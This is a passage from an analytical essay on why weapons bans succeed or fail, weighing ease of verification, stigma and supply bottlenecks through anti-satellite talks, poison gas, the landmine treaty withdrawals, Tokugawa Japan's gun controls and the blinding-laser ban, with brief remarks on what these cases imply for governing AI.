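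| Hard | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemicals, rifles before 1840 | In three of the six |
| Easy | Wide | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | In many episodes, eight of them without inspections |
| Hard | Wide | 5 | Cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953, spacecraft since 1970 | One, on biological weapons |

The last group fits the theory well. Its only treaty has no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it. Nuclear technology is a useful comparison because its civilian and military uses are just as hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to admit inspectors, and most have accepted this. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but their worry was limited to secrets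 about nuclear technology.

Drones became harder to control as their civilian uses spread. In the 1980s and 1990s armed forces owned almost all of them, and from 1987 a group of supplier countries restricted exports of models that could carry heavy payloads over long distances. The United States issued its first commercial drone licence in 2006, and industries such as farming and construction began to use drones. By 2012 the export rules covered only 7% of drone systems. Governments considered tighter controls but had agreed on none by 2020.

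### Anti-satellite weapons

Space technology gives the clearest comparison in the dataset, because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over it before and after the technology changed. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell what each Soviet one was for. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons from orbit but did not provide for inspecting satellites. American officials were confident they would notice a large deployment. They also thought neither side had much reason to cheat, since ballistic missiles could deliver a warhead more cheaply and effectively. Low demand for orbital weapons may therefore explain the treaty as well as easy detection does.

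In the 1970s both countries developed spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock with other objects. A craft that can reach a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Armed forces were starting to use satellites for navigation and targeting, and businesses were finding other uses for them.

In 1978 the Carter administration sought a ban on anti-satellite weapons that each side could verify. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked that it cover the Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as a civilian vehicle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. They in turn suspected that Soviet satellites might conceal weapons. The talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan soured relations in December 1979. In June of that year the two governments had managed to sign SALT II, a further treaty on long-range missiles.

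The Soviet Union made new proposals to limit anti-satellite weapons in the early 1980s, and President Ronald Reagan's administration rejected them. In 1984 it told Congress that some spacecraft built for other missions could attack satellites, which "makes it impossible to verify compliance" with a complete ban. Inspections might have helped, but the administration said they could expose American secrets. Another round of talks, from 1987 to 1989, also failed, although the two governments agreed in 1987 to inspections of intermediate-range missiles.

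It is hard to blame the failure on bad relations alone, because the missile talks succeeded. It is harder to rule out that each side wanted the weapons. The Soviet Union had begun testing its own in the mid-1970s, and the United States tested one successfully in 1985, a year after telling Congress that a ban was unverifiable. Governments can use verification as an excuse. Coe and Vaynman report that American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted at home, because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse and look bad. Private records are better evidence, and Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1977 meeting at which senior American officials already thought verification would be extremely difficult.

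The technical problem remains. In 2018 a British-led project called RemoveDEBRIS tested a net and a small harpoon for clearing rubbish from orbit. Either could also disable a working satellite.

### How far the evidence goes

With only 29 episodes, reclassifying one technology can noticeably change the results. Chemicals and modern biotechnology received the same scores, for narrow military use and wide civilian use that are hard to tell apart. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put chemicals in the narrow group, which has more agreements, and biotechnology in the wide one. They explain that chemical companies had fewer valuable secrets left by the 1990s and accepted inspections, while biotechnology companies fought them. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on how the negotiations went, which the scores are supposed to predict. The wide group would have two treaties in six episodes if both technologies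 counted as wide, and none in four if both counted as narrow.

The dataset's "agreements" also include caps on numbers, export rules among suppliers and limits that victors imposed on defeated countries. Few of these are category bans. Vaynman and Volpe rate several episodes as neutral because something other than detection probably decided the outcome. For example, nobody needed a treaty on rifles before 1840, when they were slow to load and few soldiers carried them.

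Coe and Vaynman assume that one state may miss the other's cheating but never accuses it falsely. This simplification matters for technologies with civilian uses. They say that a modest risk of false alarms would make deals harder without changing their main results. In Iraq, though, the mistaken belief that weapons programmes were still running helped to start a war.

Both studies are about arms control, and of the five bans discussed here, they apply directly only to those on biological weapons and blinding lasers. The dataset covers rifles but not the smooth-bore muskets of Tokugawa Japan. Cloning and embryo editing are not weapons. A government enforcing its own law against them can send police into a clinic without exposing its air bases to a foreign rival, so the conflict between openness and security largely disappears. Detection may still matter in such cases, but neither study tests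 this.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join the group that is hardest to control. They argue that inspectors could tell military AI from civilian AI only by examining a system's inner workings, and that states will refuse this because their armed forces and industries will use the same methods throughout. This forecast assumes that inspectors must examine software, but some proposals would have them monitor computing hardware instead. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states restrict harmful uses of AI rather than the technology itself, since the effects of an attack are easier to observe than the contents of a program. They accept that a state could then respond only after the damage was done.

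The submarine rules of the 1930s restricted use in this way, and they failed in wartime even though a torpedoed merchant ship is hard to hide. In the model, B complies to avoid losing a future reward, but countries already fighting each other have few such rewards left to withhold.

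## The view that bans hold where use has become shameful

Many of the governments that broke the submarine rules in the Second World War had also promised not to use poison gas. Nazi Germany murdered huge numbers of prisoners with gas, but armies hardly used it on the battlefields of Europe. No inspectors checked compliance with either promise, and a gas attack is no harder to notice than a torpedoed ship. Ease of detection therefore doesn't explain why the gas rule held on the battlefield when the submarine rules failed.

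In *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), the political scientists Price and Tannenwald attribute much of the restraint on gas to stigma. A government that uses a condemned weapon can expect outrage from allies and neutral countries, but Price and Tannenwald focus more on how condemnation changes what a government wants. Some weapons don't fit leaders' idea of what kind of country they run. If officers think gas disreputable, their army will buy little of it and seldom train with it, so its generals will have less reason to ask for it in a war. To an outsider, the effect of stigma might look like a simple lack of demand.

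A weapon doesn't attract this condemnation just by being destructive. Most Americans supported the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. By Price and Tannenwald's account, the bombing did less damage than the firestorms in Tokyo a few months earlier. The stigma against nuclear weapons developed later and applied even to small ones.

### How gas became shameful

The Hague conference of 1899 banned shells that spread poison gas, and most delegates accepted the rule because they didn't expect it to matter much. It bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and it covered only projectiles. In April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the enemy trenches. The rule didn't cover cylinders, but Germany also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with artillery. Both sides were soon using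 gas, and the ban had failed.

Price and Tannenwald think the revival of the ban on gas owed a lot to luck. After the First World War, chemical companies in Britain and the United States wanted tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive budget cuts. Both campaigned by exaggerating what gas would do in the next war. Troops could protect themselves against gas better than against the other new offensive weapons, but hardly anyone corrected the exaggerations because opponents of gas were spreading equally frightening stories. The campaign backfired by leading to new demands for a ban.

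At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts advised treating gas like high explosives and banning its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, ignored the advice and proposed that no country use gas first. He would have settled for less, but the other delegates agreed. They thought they were only repeating the 1899 rule and a clause of the Versailles Treaty that applied to Germany, and they remained free to prepare for gas warfare.

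The Washington rule was in the same treaty as Root's rule on submarines, so it never came into force either. But it became the basis for the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Hoover Institution, notes that the Protocol banned the use of gas but not stockpiling or transferring it, and that many states signed with large reservations. Price and Tannenwald doubt that governments would have agreed on any ban in the 1920s without the 1899 ban.

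People could still defend gas in public. When the US Senate debated the Protocol, Senator David Reed complained that it would force American soldiers to stab or blow up enemies whom gas would only have blinded for an hour. In 1935 and 1936 Italy used gas in Ethiopia, and some observers concluded that armies would use it routinely in the next European war.

### Shame or fear of retaliation

The usual explanation for why they didn't use gas is that each side feared the other would retaliate with it, as both had warned they would. Gas was also hard to use because it depended on the wind and burdened supply lines, and the armies were not ready for it. If this explanation is right, the war would have gone much the same way without the Geneva Protocol.

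Price and Tannenwald reply that armies have also held back when they had no retaliation to fear. Their main example is the American campaign against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels on the Pacific islands, where gas would have been very effective.

| Conflict | Could the other side reply with gas? | Did armies use gas? |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | Yes, within months | Yes, heavily |
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes |
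| Europe, 1939–45 | Yes | Hardly at all |
| United States against Japan, Pacific islands | No, according to Price and Tannenwald | No |
| Korean War | No, according to Price and Tannenwald | No |

Fear of retaliation explains Ethiopia and wartime Europe. It is a weaker explanation for the First World War, when both sides kept using gas after both had it, and for the last two rows. Stigma fits every row except Ethiopia. Price and Tannenwald argue that the taboo protected only countries that Europeans considered "civilised". This argument has some historical support, though it is also convenient for their view. Italy argued at the time that Ethiopia was unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation, and the 1899 rule had left countries outside the agreement unprotected.

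It is harder to settle whether gas was of little military use. Price and Tannenwald point out that military establishments often judged it favourably, and that experts never agreed it was useless. Most historians of the Second World War give some weight to the warnings, to public and official disgust, and to the armies' lack of preparation. Some of them find that law and morality were not central to the immediate decisions, but accept that legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming standard equipment, which helps to explain why the armies were unprepared.

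Fear of retaliation also doesn't fully explain why governments held back from using gas, because they bombed cities even though they could expect revenge for that too. Part of the explanation is probably that "no gas" is an unusually clear rule, which two enemies can follow without talking to each other, whereas bombing can spread gradually from factories to whole cities. But the treaties also helped to establish gas as the weapon to avoid. In Europe, fear and stigma probably both mattered. The Pacific is better evidence that stigma mattered by itself, provided that Japan really could not have retaliated.

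What governments say about gas has changed more clearly than how they use it. Germany in 1915 and Senator Reed in the 1920s both argued that gas was no worse than other weapons. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s but did not admit it until the last year of the war. Even then, it did not argue that gas was no worse than other weapons. It said it supported the general ban but had a right to defend its territory.

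Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the large gas attack in Syria that year was strengthening the taboo on chemical weapons, and noted that both sides denied responsibility. The denials give the argument some support, since people rarely lie about things they aren't ashamed of. But if restraint and violation both count as evidence for the taboo, it is hard to see what would count against it. A fair test would be whether a government used gas openly and other countries did not object. Syrian government forces used gas again in later years, so the outcry of 2013 did not stop them.

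### Grafting, shock and the value of early bans

Campaigners rarely create a stigma from nothing. Price calls tying a new weapon to one that people already condemn "grafting". Campaigners against gas could draw on a much older disgust at poison. Moon (2008) finds in *The development of the norm against the use of poison* that military manuals widely treated poisoning as the act of a criminal rather than a soldier, because it was treacherous and invisible.

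Campaigns also rely on shock, the public outrage when people learn what a weapon does to its victims. Campaigners against landmines could point to farmers and children whom mines had maimed, and could also appeal to the established rule against attacking civilians. E-International Relations' *A Bloodless War* adds that guns are often defended by saying that people do the killing, but this defence doesn't work for mines because nobody chooses a mine's victim.

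Supporters of an advance ban have no victims to show yet, so they depend more on grafting, which means linking the new technology to something already condemned. In the 1990s, for example, the Red Cross compared laser weapons with the gas that had blinded soldiers in 1918. Shocking the public matters less when governments only have to persuade one another, as they did over explosive bullets in 1868.

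Some scholars of the laws of war think that acting early is worthwhile even when the first rule fails. They compare three advance bans, on explosive bullets, bombing from the air and blinding lasers, and suggest asking both whether each ban restrained the weapon and how later lawmakers used it. The ban on explosive bullets helped produce the one on expanding bullets. Bombing is a harder case for their view because the early rules did little to prevent it.

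The unadopted draft rules of 1923 forbade bombing to terrorise civilians, but by 1945 air forces had burned down much of urban Germany and Japan. Yet the League of Nations cited the draft when it condemned air raids on Spain and China in the 1930s. A Tokyo court relied on it in 1963 when it considered the legality of the atomic bombings. In 1977, states agreed on formal rules for air attacks on targets on land.

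This history shows that lawyers reuse old rules, but it doesn't show that they needed to. After the Second World War, states had plenty of other reasons to restrict bombing and might well have done so without the 1923 draft. Even if the draft helped, the restrictions came 54 years later. Gas is a better example of an early rule helping a later one, since the delegates of the 1920s apparently agreed to a ban partly because they thought one already existed. The 1899 rule was easy to accept when nobody had a gas shell, and it made later, more demanding rules seem like nothing new.

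*Why Norms Rarely Die* (2022), by Sarah Percy and Wayne Sandholtz, makes the related argument that states may modify or replace an international norm but seldom abandon it altogether. If so, we can learn little about whether a ban has failed from a violation or even a war, and we need to follow the ban for decades. The recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty are a good test of this argument, because several governments have openly decided that they need the weapon again.

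### The landmine treaty

By the mid-1990s, talks on mines at the United Nations had produced only modest limits, because every state had to agree. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited governments to skip those talks and come to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban, and 122 countries did so in December 1997. The treaty's members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or disturbs them. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten. Mines designed to destroy vehicles remain legal.

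Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and that 32 members have cleared all their known minefields. The number of states with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. For years even the major powers that had refused to join largely avoided using the mines. Stigma could explain that, although some of them may have had little need for mines in those years.

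Poland's behaviour is stronger evidence. It joined the anti-personnel mine treaty in 2012 and had destroyed its stock by 2016, according to Sandboxx's *Poland withdraws from anti-personnel mine treaty in response to Russian aggression*. Russia had seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, so Poland finished giving up its mines when it already had reason to fear an invasion. Its desire for good standing with its allies may have mattered as much as disgust at the weapon, but that is also social pressure.

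Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led some member states to reconsider the mine ban treaty. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving it. Charter 97's *Poland, Baltic States Withdraw From Treaty On Banning Anti-Personnel Mines* reports that they cited the growing threat to NATO members that border Russia and Belarus. Finland soon followed.

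| Country | Position | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Left | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Left | January 2026 |
| Poland | Left | 20 February 2026 |
| Ukraine | Says it has suspended the treaty during the war | 2025 |

These were the treaty's first withdrawals, and *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls them the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. An analysis on ReliefWeb argues that the governments mainly wanted to show that they would do anything to defend themselves, and that the mines may harm their own citizens more than an invader. Even if that is right, it suggests that the stigma has weakened, because a government would be unlikely to show its resolve with a shameful weapon unless it thought its voters and allies would approve.

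The withdrawals fit the low-demand view fairly well, since the countries that left were those with the most use for mines. But Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty. Its border is much shorter than Finland's, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that fear of Russia did not force every neighbour to leave.

Elsewhere the treaty has kept nearly all its members. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined recently, and 162 countries now belong, down from 166 before the withdrawals took effect. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025. The withdrawals can't explain much of that figure, because about half the casualties were in Myanmar, which never joined the treaty, and in Syria, where people were returning to land mined during the civil war. The article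 also lists Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran among recent users of mines, so restraint outside the treaty has weakened too.

The stigma seems to have survived only in part among the countries that left. None of them has argued that mines are harmless to civilians. Finland says it still supports the treaty's humanitarian goals and will keep helping with mine clearance, according to European Interest's *Finland withdraws from Ottawa Convention to enhance its defence capabilities*. Yet Brussels Signal (2025) reports that Lithuania planned to start making anti-personnel mines in early 2026, in cooperation with Finland. These governments debated mines in parliament and announced their plans, whereas Iraq hid its gas for years. They still seem to regard mines as regrettable, but they no longer seem to think that using them would disgrace a country under threat.

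Ukraine is in a different position because the treaty does not let a country leave during a war. Its government says it can suspend its obligations until the fighting ends. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the campaign to ban mines, calls this unlawful. UN News (2025) describes signs that Ukraine laid new mines in 2024 and 2025, some apparently from drones.

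## The view that bans hold where few hands control the means: guns in Tokugawa Japan

Landmines are cheap and simple to produce, so Lithuania could plan to make them within a year of recommending its own withdrawal from the mine-ban treaty. The bottleneck explanation applies to technologies that need something scarcer, such as a rare material, a large factory or a skill that takes years to learn. An authority that controls the scarce thing can enforce a ban by watching a few dozen workshops instead of searching millions of homes. Other people may still want the technology and feel no shame about it, but they can't easily get it. Proposals to limit AI through the few firms that make advanced chips use the same reasoning.

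The explanation also requires that no outside rival has the technology, because a government facing such a rival has a strong reason to end its ban.

Tokugawa Japan is the best-known example, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears, because historians have shown that the country still had a great many guns. The geographer Jared Diamond is wrong to say in *How to Get Rich* that Japan had no guns left after the samurai, its warrior class, licensed fewer and fewer gun factories. He thinks a ban like this could work only in an isolated country. Some European princes banned firearms too, but armed neighbours either conquered them or sold them guns again.

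### Perrin's account

Most English-language versions of the story go back to *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin served as a soldier in the Korean War, where, according to the Nippon Foundation, he learned that a Japanese army carrying guns had reached the Chinese border centuries earlier. He later presented Japan's retreat from guns as an encouraging example for people trying to control nuclear weapons.

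In the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought two matchlocks to the Japanese island of Tanegashima in 1543. A matchlock is a gun that uses a smouldering cord to light the powder. Japan was in a long civil war, and its smiths were soon making many copies. In 1575 the warlord Oda Nobunaga used massed gunners to win the battle of Nagashino. By the 1590s, when Japan invaded Korea, gunners made up about 30% of its forces.

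In *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, the blogger lupusyonderboy summarizes Perrin's account of what happened next. Tokugawa Ieyasu won control of the country in 1600. In 1607 his government ordered gun and gunpowder makers to move to Nagahama, near Kyoto, and to clear every order with officials in Edo, now Tokyo. A commissioner of guns approved almost no orders except the shogun's own. The shogun also paid the gunsmiths a salary even when they made nothing, which gave them less reason to sell in secret. Around 1625 only 44 gunsmith families lived in Nagahama.

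By 1673, on this account, the shogunate was ordering 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next, an average of just under 200 a year. At that rate, gunsmiths could not have made enough guns in the 32 years between the matchlock's arrival and the battle of Nagashino to arm the 10,000 gunners Perrin places there. Both the order rate and the number of gunners are uncertain. The Nippon Foundation puts 3,000 gunners at the battle, and some historians treat the 53 and 334 guns as totals for about half a century.

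Perrin concluded that the Japanese had almost no guns left after 1637 and did without them for more than two centuries. He thought they gave up guns because they wanted to restore a code of honour that guns had damaged, looked down on Western culture, and could safely disarm while foreigners believed Japan was too strong to invade. Perrin quotes John Rodgers, an American naval officer who visited Tanegashima in 1855 and thought the islanders "seemed scarcely to know the use of firearms".

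### Guns in the villages

Historians of Japan have largely rejected Perrin's conclusion. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, brings together Japanese research and calls the story of strict early gun control a myth. The story often begins in 1588, when Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who ruled before the Tokugawa, ordered farmers to surrender their weapons. The first article of the order listed guns, but the second mentioned only swords. Officials mostly collected swords, and one list from Kaga province records 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, but no guns.

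Enomoto argues that Hideyoshi mainly wanted to distinguish samurai from everyone else. Carrying two swords in public was a sign of rank, unlike keeping a gun in a farmhouse. Local registers show how many guns villagers kept under the Tokugawa.

| Place | Year | Guns recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of Kumamoto, in the south-west | 1634 | 1,630 in villages |
| The same area | 1641 | 2,173 in villages |
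| Matsumoto, in central Japan | 1687 | More than 1,000 in villages, against 200 held by samurai |
| Shiiba, a mountain area in the south-west | 1745 | 436 among 955 households |
| The same area | 1836 | 586 |

The lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns after a large revolt in 1637 and 1638, but his successor returned them in 1639. A government trying to rid the country of guns would hardly have allowed that, especially in an area that had just rebelled.

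The reference site Samurai Archives cites estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation nationwide at any one time. These estimates are based on the number of samurai, so the true figure may be much higher. It is also hard to say how far the number had fallen. A Portuguese traveller put it at 300,000 in 1556, but gunsmiths would have had to make more than 20,000 a year from 1543 to reach that total. We can infer little from Rodgers's impression of one small island about the mountain villages, where people used guns regularly.

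Perrin's story is also cited as an example of stigma. In the version that Enomoto criticises, samurai came to despise the gun as a coward's weapon, and some scholars say the ban built on existing respect for the sword. But *Displaying authority* (Lauro, 2012) shows that the shoguns and their lords displayed guns at weddings, funerals and New Year celebrations. A painted screen of a shogun's heir visiting a shrine in 1642 includes ten matchlocks in scarlet covers. Rulers probably would not have displayed a weapon they thought shameful. Samurai also studied marksmanship as a martial art, and shooting schools spread. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) similarly finds that guns served as anything from farm tools to ceremonial objects, depending on who owned them.

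Modern Japan's strict gun laws don't continue a Tokugawa ban either. Enomoto traces them to 1945, when the American-led occupation ordered the police to disarm the population. By the end of March 1946 the police had collected 384,212 hunting rifles and 395,891 other rifles.

### What the shogunate restricted

The shogunate did regulate guns, and sometimes harshly. Its rules changed over time and lords applied them unevenly, but they covered four main things.

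| What officials controlled | Main restriction | What stayed legal |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | Gunsmiths at Nagahama needed approval for each order and could not share their methods | Work for the shogunate and other approved buyers |
| Owners | Villagers needed permission or a licence | Samurai could own guns by right of birth |
| Purposes | From 1610, villagers could not use guns in fights over land or water | Hunting, scaring animals away from crops and, rarely, self-defence |
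| Places | Guards on the main roads searched for guns on their way into Edo, and by 1645 officials had banned ownership in the surrounding area | Licensed guns in farming and mountain villages |

Officials confiscated village guns in several provinces in the 1630s and 1640s. The shogunate issued more lasting rules in 1657 for the Kantō, the region around Edo, to keep guns away from bandits and masterless samurai. In 1661 it told lords and magistrates there to license hunters and confiscate other guns. In the 1680s the shogun Tokugawa Tsunayoshi extended similar rules to the rest of the country.

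*The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell, 2009) argues that villagers and officials came to see rural guns as farm equipment. Samurai Archives summarises how the system worked. Hunters owned their guns outright, because they depended on them for a living, and carried licences written on small wooden boards. A farmer's gun usually belonged to the authorities, at least on paper, and the farmer borrowed it to frighten off boar and deer. Farmers had to return a "two-season" gun after the height of the growing season. They could keep a "four-season" gun nearly all year, but had to return it for a few days before borrowing it again. Most farmers probably skipped this step and kept the gun at home.

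Hunting guns and guns for scaring animals were physically identical, though until 1709 farmers who were only scaring animals had to fire blanks. An inspector could not tell from a gun how its owner used it, so the rules relied on registers and on neighbours who knew. The domain, as a lord's territory was called, kept the register, but the village did most of the daily work. Enomoto describes a village that refused to renew one man's permission because it thought him selfish, and gave the gun to someone it trusted. Villagers needed permission to repair a gun or pass it to an heir, and they sealed guns that nobody was using.

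Officials confiscated many guns under this system, though a villager with a good reason could still have one. In Matsumoto, they inspected 1,040 guns, confiscated 500, and allowed 439 for scaring animals, 87 for hunting and 14 for self-defence. In Kishū, south of Osaka, they confiscated 8,013 guns and left 6,994 in use.

The closest thing to a complete ban was the rule against using guns on other people. The 1610 order threatened death for everyone in a village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Enomoto cites villages that owned hundreds of weapons but did not use them for fear of the government. Lords and villagers also seem to have reached an informal understanding. Protesters might bring guns to an uprising, but they fired them as signals, and lords seldom fired on protesters. The naval powers of the 1930s had also agreed to restrict one use of a weapon, the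 submarine, but no higher authority could punish all sides.

### Control, peace or isolation

Historians still have to explain why Japan made fewer guns and why its guns changed so little. Lauro cites a combination of the absence of war, the shogunate's restrictions and limited contact with the outside world. Perrin's critics put most weight on peace. The historian Conrad Totman, quoted by lupusyonderboy, wrote that "Guns went out of style because war ended", and the historian Peter Lorge argued that peace made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant.

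Alexander Astroth partly defended Perrin in a 2013 article, arguing that the shogunate deliberately ended gun manufacture and development in the seventeenth century. Its controls stopped the lords from buying guns at home or abroad, which left the shogunate with little need to make guns for itself.

The timing gives Astroth some support. Large-scale fighting ended in 1615, apart from the revolt of 1637, yet the gunsmiths of Sakai, a port near Osaka, went from making about 290 guns a year in the 1620s to about 2,500 a year in the 1660s. If peace alone had made guns unwanted, output should have fallen soon after 1615. Output fell most sharply in the 1670s and around 1700, after officials had tightened the rules on ownership. By then Sakai was making at most a few hundred guns a year.

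The same figures are a problem for Perrin's argument, because the boom in Sakai came decades after the controls of 1607. The rules of 1657 may have encouraged people to buy guns at first, by clarifying which uses were legal. The number of registered guns peaked in 1666 and 1667.

Later evidence also suggests that the restrictions held back real demand. In the eighteenth century farmers were clearing new land and wanted guns to protect it. Gunsmiths at Sakai and at Kunitomo, the gunmaking village at Nagahama, needed official approval for sales, so they lost much of this trade to local smiths. The shogunate did not let Kunitomo's makers accept private orders until 1731, or Sakai's until 1746. Many farmers bought or inherited guns without registering them. In the late 1830s inspectors found such "hidden guns" in 498 villages in the Kantō. Most were for ordinary farm work, and the inspectors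 usually registered the guns or took them out of use without punishing the owners.

But farmers wanted guns for use against boar, which doesn't tell us whether anyone wanted them for war. The best evidence of that comes from Sendai, a wealthy domain in the north. *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a text for visitors published by Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT), reports that Sendai's lord secretly sent craftspeople to Kunitomo to learn gunmaking, then set up a works at home that produced guns until the nineteenth century. At least one lord thus wanted a supply of guns badly enough to deceive the shogun in peacetime. The case also shows a weakness in the bottleneck. The shogunate could keep its gunsmiths in one town, but it also had to stop them from teaching anyone else, and here it failed to.

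The lords had other reasons not to rearm. From 1635 the shogunate made them spend alternate years in Edo and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. The journeys and the second household used up money that might have paid for an army. Gun control was one part of this system, so the long peace can't be credited to it alone. The shogunate's hold over the lords also helped keep the peace, which in turn made the controls easier to maintain.

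Astroth's claim about innovation is harder to accept in full. Kunitomo's makers kept improving the matchlock, with lighter barrels and new parts such as screws. They did not adopt the flintlock, which lights the powder with a spark from a flint and was replacing the matchlock in Europe. Japanese gunsmiths knew about flintlocks and occasionally made them. According to Samurai Archives, they may have preferred the matchlock partly because it had less recoil. People scaring deer and samurai on parade also had little need for a faster gun. Weak demand explains the lack of new designs at least as well as a deliberate ban does.

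Japan's isolation was also only partial. After 1639 the Dutch were the only Europeans who could trade with Japan, and only from Nagasaki. But the historian Wigen describes growing criticism of the "closed country" label, because Japan kept substantial ties with its Asian neighbours. The Dutch also gave one shogun a flintlock in 1721, so Japan's rulers could learn about better guns. For about two centuries, though, no foreign army gave the rulers an urgent reason to adopt them. The limits on trade also helped the shogunate control the supply of guns, since a lord who could not get them from Nagahama could not easily import them either.

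In the most plausible account, peace reduced the demand for weapons of war, state control limited who could get the guns that people still wanted, and the lack of a foreign threat meant that keeping old designs did little harm to the shogun or the lords.

### When the foreign fleets arrived

Japan's rulers began to worry about foreign weapons before any fleet forced them to act. Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, notes that Western-style gunnery reached Japan after the Opium War, which China lost to Britain in 1842. On 8 July 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with a squadron of warships, and the following year Japan agreed to open ports to American ships. In 1855 the shogunate planned to make 10,000 guns. By 1861 contractors were making thousands of guns for it, and it planned to copy a newer American rifle. It also urged the lords, whom it had spent two centuries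 disarming, to make guns themselves.

This reversal is good evidence that the old policy depended on the lack of outside rivals. The shogunate still had its gun commissioners, registers and licences, and most of the country was still at peace. The main change was the foreign threat. This was an imperfect natural experiment, because the government was also short of money and its hold over the countryside was already weakening. But the shogun ended the restrictions because he now needed the weapons himself, not because of smuggling.

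Japan was still making matchlocks when the fleets arrived, and after the shogunate fell, the new government fitted thousands of old ones with modern firing mechanisms, so the fleets do not show that the country had forgotten how to make or use guns. Nor do they show that gun control had deprived Japan of two centuries of progress in small arms, because Western armies adopted the rifle as their standard weapon only around the middle of the nineteenth century. Before that, their infantry mostly used smoothbore muskets, which, like matchlocks, were inaccurate at long range. In one test that Hoya cites, 20 men firing at a large target 300 yards away hit it with 16% of their shots from muskets and 55% from the new rifles.

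Japan's matchlocks were far inferior to those rifles. In 1865 the Satsuma domain, in the far south-west, set up a metal target at 200 yards. Its matchlock experts mostly missed, and their few hits left faint marks. An 11-year-old boy with an American breech-loading rifle, which loads from the rear, sent bullets halfway through the metal.

Rearmament was also dangerous for the shogunate. By Hoya's count, Satsuma bought about 6,600 guns through Nagasaki around 1867 and 1868. In 1866 an observer from another domain watched riflemen from Chōshū, one of the shogunate's opponents, and admired how quickly they loaded and took cover. Howell (2024), in *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition*, argues that military reform and new technology played a part in the political upheaval of these years, and that warfare was not merely a consequence of it. Satsuma and Chōshū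 led the forces that defeated the shogunate in 1868, so its founders seem to have been right to fear well-armed lords.

Perrin's comparison with nuclear weapons works better if Japan stands for the whole world, as lupusyonderboy suggests, rather than for one country in it. A worldwide ban would leave no outsiders whose fleet could upset it. But no government has the power over other governments that the shogun had within Japan. He could summon the lords to Edo, keep their families there and pay the gunsmiths to do nothing, and even he did not stop Sendai.

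## Blinding lasers: whether states gave up anything they wanted

Unlike the Tokugawa gun controls, the ban on blinding lasers came before any army had issued the weapons in large numbers. Governments adopted it in October 1995, and there is still no confirmed use of a blinding laser in battle. This may show that states can stop a weapon early, or only that they will give up a weapon they don't much want.

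A laser needs little power to blind someone because the eye focuses the beam onto a small point on the retina. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) says this makes visible and near-infrared light about 100,000 times as intense. The beam can burn the retina or burst its blood vessels, and doctors cannot reverse the damage.

### From science fiction to a treaty

Sweden proposed banning blinding lasers during the talks that led to a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. Watts reports that states rejected the ban, partly because they feared it would affect other military lasers. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using laser weapons against people was illegal. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recalls that a few states interested in the weapons objected, while most others thought such weapons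 were science fiction. The conference merely asked governments to take care when developing new weapons.

Between 1989 and 1991 the International Committee of the Red Cross, where Doswald-Beck was a lawyer, held four meetings of experts. Opponents of a ban had argued that it was better to be blinded than killed, so one meeting compared blindness with other war injuries. Human Rights Watch cites studies of particular wars in which 10% of casualties were permanently incapacitated and 60% recovered completely. It also points out that a blinded soldier is easier to shoot, so lasers would not necessarily save lives. At the last meeting the experts still disagreed about whether blinding was already illegal, but most favoured a new treaty rule.

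The opportunity for a ban came from the campaign against landmines. States had agreed to review the 1980 convention, mainly to strengthen its rules on mines, and Sweden persuaded them to allow other subjects. At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, 25 countries supported a rule on lasers. Only the United States opposed any such rule. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said a rule would create difficulties for legitimate lasers that would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The review conference was likely to require consensus, so a single government could have blocked the ban.

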